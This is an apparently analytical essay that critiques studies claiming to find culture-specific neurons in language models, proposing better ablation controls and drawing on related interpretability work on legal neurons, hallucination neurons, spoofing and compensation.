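General damage fits Llama but not Gemma-3-27B, which lost a fifth of its above-chance score on CulturalBench and very little on the controls.

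### The missing control

None of the controls tests ordinary facts, such as which metal is liquid at room temperature. QNLI and MRPC supply the sentences the model has to judge, and much of the knowledge CommonsenseQA requires is about everyday matters. So the neurons might help the model recall facts of every kind.

Yamamoto and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. They connect the large effect of MLP neurons with earlier evidence, not specific to culture, that MLPs support the recall of knowledge.

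The modest fall on the CommonsenseQA control doesn't rule out general recall either. By a rough estimate, 27% of its questions need reference facts, which needn't be cultural. If accuracy fell only on those questions, and by as much as it did on CulturalBench, the overall fall would be about the size seen in Gemma-3-12B. It would also be within two points of the actual fall for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen. The actual fall was larger than this for phi-4, Falcon3 and Llama, probably in part because ablation did some wider damage.

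Switching off the neurons identified for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, which wouldn't happen if they were a general recall mechanism. But those neurons could store facts about Mexico's rivers and presidents as well as its food, so results for single countries don't show whether the neurons are specific to culture.

A better control would use questions in BLEnD's format that differ only in what they ask about:

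| Question | Cultural mechanism | Store of facts about countries | General factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a common snack in Spain? | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| What is the longest river in Spain? | Holds | Falls | Falls |
| Which metal is liquid at room temperature? | Holds | Holds | Falls |

The three sets would need similar scores before the ablation, because ablation may remove weakly learned facts more easily than well-learned ones. Researchers would also have to say what they mean by culture to interpret the river questions. The benchmark CultureScope counts geography as part of culture, so under its definition a fall in scores on those questions might count as a success.

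### One dissociation or two?

Porteus's patients got worse at mazes but not at verbal tests, a pattern psychologists call a single dissociation. But mazes may simply be more sensitive to any injury, just as a tired person may fail a hard crossword but still read a newspaper. To rule out this explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which other patients get worse at verbal tests but can still do mazes.

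For neurons, this means choosing a second list with a different subject. The figures below are invented.

| Neurons switched off | Change on culture quiz | Change on chemistry quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with culture questions | −20 | −4 |
| Chosen with chemistry questions | −3 | −18 |

The first row alone could mean that the culture quiz is more fragile. But fragility can't be the whole explanation, because in the second row the chemistry score is the one that falls. The published culture experiments have only the first row, since Yamamoto and colleagues never switched off neurons selected with a non-cultural test.

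The study compared neurons found only with BLEnD, which tests everyday facts, and neurons found only with NormAd, which tests etiquette. If ablating each set had clearly done more damage to its own benchmark, that would count against a common mechanism for the two kinds of knowledge. Ablating the BLEnD-only neurons did far more damage to BLEnD than ablating the NormAd-only neurons, but the NormAd-only neurons did only slightly more damage to NormAd, so this is at most a hint of separate mechanisms.

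### Legal neurons

The closest study to the missing experiment is about legal reasoning. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same activation-times-gradient score on seven tasks. Three were legal tasks covering China, the US and Switzerland, and the other four were mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that scored highest and tested the model on all seven tasks.

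In Gemma-3-12B, switching off one task's neurons brought that task's score close to zero and tended not to affect the others. This happened for each task, so a single fragile test can't explain it. In Qwen3-14B, switching off one task's neurons badly lowered scores on nearly all the tasks. The damage became specific only after Onami and colleagues excluded the neurons that appeared on all seven lists.

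| Model | Neurons on each list | On all seven lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) |

Yamamoto and colleagues looked for culture neurons in all three models, among others. Their subtraction and filter should remove many neurons that help with every task, but nobody has reported how many of these remain. Taking the neurons on all seven lists out of the culture-general list and repeating the ablation would show how much of the cultural damage depends on them. This test would be especially useful for Llama, which has the most shared neurons and showed the widest damage.

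The legal study has a serious fault, however. PIQA, the test of physical common sense, has two options per question, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 50% by guessing. Gemma scored 1.4%, so it had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The neurons may have more to do with each task's prompt and answer format than with law or medicine.

The original scores are suspect for the same reason. Switching off random neurons raised Gemma's score on Chinese law from 28.5% to 51.6% and lowered its score on Swiss law from 39.8% to 7.4%. Removing neurons at random is unlikely to teach a model Chinese law, so the unaltered model probably often failed to answer in the expected form.

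In three models, switching off the neurons identified for one legal test also tended to reduce performance on the other two, and Onami and colleagues suggest that some legal neurons span jurisdictions. This repeats the inference about culture and has the same weakness. The neurons identified for the legal tests also overlapped a lot with those for medicine and physical common sense, and all five tests are multiple choice.

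### Hallucination neurons

A neuron can predict an outcome without controlling it, like the feature that Arif and colleagues found in Qwen. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied neurons that predict when a model will answer wrongly. An earlier study had used general knowledge questions to find such neurons, which made up less than 0.1% of those in the MLPs. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a classifier on neuron activity in each of six domains, using five models, and tested each classifier on the other domains. The average AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 in a new one.

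So neurons found with one set of questions may not have a general role. But the domains also differ in what the model has to do. In one, for example, it classifies the sentiment of financial news, and in another it judges whether code is vulnerable. Transfer was best between law and science (about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both need structured reasoning, but both also use multiple-choice questions.

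Setting the neurons to zero in three of the models changed the rate of wrong answers within a domain by only 0.19 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Good prediction was therefore almost no guide to what ablation would do. The culture-general neurons pass this test easily, since switching them off does lower cultural scores.

The null result could also be due to the small number of neurons, since a small group can matter a little without visibly changing scores. The counts that Vaddi and Vaddi give for individual classifiers range from 55 to 171. Onami and colleagues found that switching off the top 100 neurons made little difference on their tasks, and that scores fell clearly only somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

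### Necessary or sufficient?

Ablation shows that certain neurons are necessary for the model to answer as it normally does in the setting tested, but not that they carry the answer or would be sufficient to produce it. Similarly, pulling a fuse silences a car radio even though the fuse doesn't produce the music.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, measured the two properties separately for attention heads that help a model read a website's address from a record. Their method would carry over to culture. Take the CulturalBench question about what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (packets of tissues), and a copy that leaves out Singapore. Then run both versions and copy the values of the chosen neurons from one run to the other:

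necessity = log P(tissues, Singapore named) − log P(tissues, Singapore named, neurons from the other version)

sufficiency = log P(tissues, no country, neurons from the Singapore version) − log P(tissues, no country)

If the neurons carry the information about Singapore, necessity and sufficiency should both be high. If the model needs the neurons to answer but they don't carry that information, necessity may still be high, but copying their activations into the model's run on the question without a country should have little effect. Veselovsky and colleagues came close to a sufficiency test when they copied activations between languages, which changed the country the model assumed. But they copied the whole activation vector, so their result doesn't show which neurons were responsible.

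Kadir and colleagues searched for important heads in two ways. The second search found only three to five of the 20 heads from the first, yet removing either set did as much damage as removing the other. So when removing one set of parts damages a model, removing a different set may do as much. This may partly explain why the culture neurons found with BLEnD and NormAd overlapped so little.

They also used the 20 heads to build a detector for prompts that retrieve network information, and it scored almost perfectly on held-out data. But when they kept the question and deleted the record it referred to, the detector still fired every time in all five models, because it was responding to the wording of the question. The search with BLEnD had no equivalent control that deleted only the country.

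### What zeroing does besides deleting

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on most questions and 4 on questions about Britain. Setting it to 3 every time would delete the information about Britain. Setting it to zero would delete that information too, but it would also give the later layers a value that may never have occurred in training.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can also make a model treat one question as if it were another. To reduce it, they replace a component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average:

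a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss over all inputs

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. Since the best constant and the random replacement both remove all information about the input, any extra damage from the random one must come from spoofing.

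They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences that required it to work out who receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP module, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing it, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average value. These percentages may not apply to culture neurons. The median component probably matters little for such a narrow task, so most of the harm from zeroing it would be spoofing. The share could be quite different for neurons that researchers chose because they matter.

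The control benchmarks can't rule out spoofing. A neuron's activation might be far from zero whenever a question names a country and close to zero otherwise. Zeroing it would then disturb the model mainly on cultural tests, even if the neuron held no cultural knowledge.

Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over many BLEnD questions would be a useful check. The average keeps whatever is the same for every question, such as a signal that the answer should be a letter, and removes what distinguishes a question about Spain from one about Iran. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found a practical reason to prefer averages, which is that more of the model had to be kept to maintain good performance when the rest was replaced with zeros.

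### Other parts can make up the loss

Zeroing a component can exaggerate its importance, but ablation can also understate it if other components compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Some later MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the final score by only about three.

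Individual facts may have backups too. Kadir and colleagues cite several studies in which more than one neuron carried the same fact, so the others could still supply it when any one was switched off.

This makes it harder to interpret a control task whose scores hold after ablation. QNLI scores might hold because the model doesn't use those neurons for QNLI, or because it has better backups for that task than for cultural questions. Backups could also explain the outsized fall in WorldValuesBench scores when the researchers switched off the neurons on the BLEnD and NormAd lists together.

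Layers also adjust to each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to a token's vector. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites and 0 no relation. When the researchers altered one layer's contribution, the next layer changed the strength of its correction.

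The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where most of the culture-general neurons are. Some of what those neurons add to the vector may therefore disappear one layer later. A score or an ablation measures what is left after such corrections, which may differ from what the neuron represents.

### A harder comparison than random neurons

Most randomly chosen neurons contribute little to any particular answer. If ablating neurons selected by attribution score reduces performance more than ablating random ones, the selected neurons matter for the task. This result can't show that they matter because of culture, since ablating neurons that every task depends on would also reduce performance more.

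A stricter comparison would switch off neurons chosen for their high scores on a chemistry quiz, taken from the same layers as the cultural neurons and with similar typical values. If this lowered CulturalBench scores as much, the original neurons should no longer be called cultural. If it lowered them much less, general damage and general recall would both become less likely explanations for the original result.

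### Do such neurons hold knowledge?

The culture studies build on work on knowledge neurons, which proposed that a few MLP neurons can store a fact such as the capital of Canada. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search method to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. In the model BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, and singular and plural were about as easy to localise as facts.

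Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including some that weren't part of the search, such as "several". It also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. A culture neuron could work the same way, linking "Greece" with "olives" without representing anything about Greek life.

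Switching off the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Small effect size is a weaker objection to the result for the culture-general neurons, because switching them off lowered BLEnD scores by 21 to 30 points. However, the comparison is between one neuron and several thousand.

Niu and colleagues also tested a method that rewrites facts in a model's MLP weights. After they changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed a sentence beginning with Rome by calling it the capital of Italy. After another edit, it named a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache but still named a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of wording, not knowledge. This seems too strong if it means that the patterns contain no information about the world, since people also recall some facts more easily in one direction. But the results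 do show that changing a model's answer to one wording is poor evidence that the method has located the underlying fact.

Finding where a model carries a fact also doesn't tell researchers where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, restored the original values at a few layers, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Then they edited the fact at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Locating the facts by zeroing led to the same conclusion.

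Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that developers could update cultural knowledge by editing the modules with the most culture-general neurons. This may work, but the location of the neurons is no reason to expect it to. Someone would have to compare edits to those modules with edits to others.

### How strong is the defenders' case?

Hase and colleagues themselves offer a defence of localisation. Where a model carries a fact and where best to change it are different questions, so a failed edit needn't mean that the fact was located wrongly. They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. On this view, the culture neurons can be the ones this particular model uses, even if another part could have served the same function.

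McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives researchers a signal. If removing neurons does a lot of damage despite any backups, those neurons clearly matter for the task. This supports the claim that the neurons matter for the cultural benchmarks where scores fell. It doesn't support the claim that they are irrelevant to the controls, because backups may have compensated for their loss.

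Defenders can also point out that the cross-benchmark result could easily have come out differently. If the list of neurons had merely fitted BLEnD's quirks, ablating them would have had little effect on CulturalBench scores, since that benchmark has different authors and a different prompt. A sceptic who blames format for one result and fragile models for another needs several explanations where defenders need one. This is a good argument against most of the rival explanations, but not against general factual recall, which alone can explain the falls in scores on everyday facts and customs, and probably much of the fall on etiquette.

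People use general memory to understand cultures, and a model may reasonably do the same, so neurons that help with both Spanish food and chemistry could still be essential to cultural understanding. But if those neurons are part of a general memory, the original inference fails, because lower scores on four cultural benchmarks after ablation show only that all four require memory, as a chemistry exam does.

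### From a mechanism to a valid test

Even the experiments proposed here would not test whether the benchmark measures cultural understanding. Suppose someone found all the neurons that a model uses to recite chess openings, and proved that it uses them for nothing else. This would explain the model's score on a test of openings, but it wouldn't show that the test measures skill at chess.

The search for culture neurons is also circular, because neurons get a higher attribution score when they make the official answer more likely. If BLEnD's answer key gave jelly as the usual snack for British preschoolers, neurons that pushed the model towards jelly would rank as cultural. Switching them off would lower the BLEnD score, and the experiment would look like a success. Agreement across benchmarks helps only where their errors differ, and all four benchmarks leave out conversation and most disagreement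 within countries.

Researchers can use ablation to expose a bad test more easily than to validate a good one. If a score collapsed when they switched off neurons that only handle answer letters, the benchmark would clearly be measuring something other than culture. If the score held up, that would rule out only that objection. Cronbach and Meehl likewise treated the study of processes as one kind of evidence among several, alongside a test's relations with things outside it.

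The culture-general neurons could help test whether quiz scores relate to performance on practical tasks. Researchers could switch these neurons off and ask the model for advice about nursery food for a parent new to Leeds. If that advice and the quiz scores both got worse, while advice about mending a bicycle stayed as good as before, this would suggest that the quiz and the practical task rely on some of the same neurons. But people who know British nurseries would first have to judge which advice was good, because ablation can't show that.
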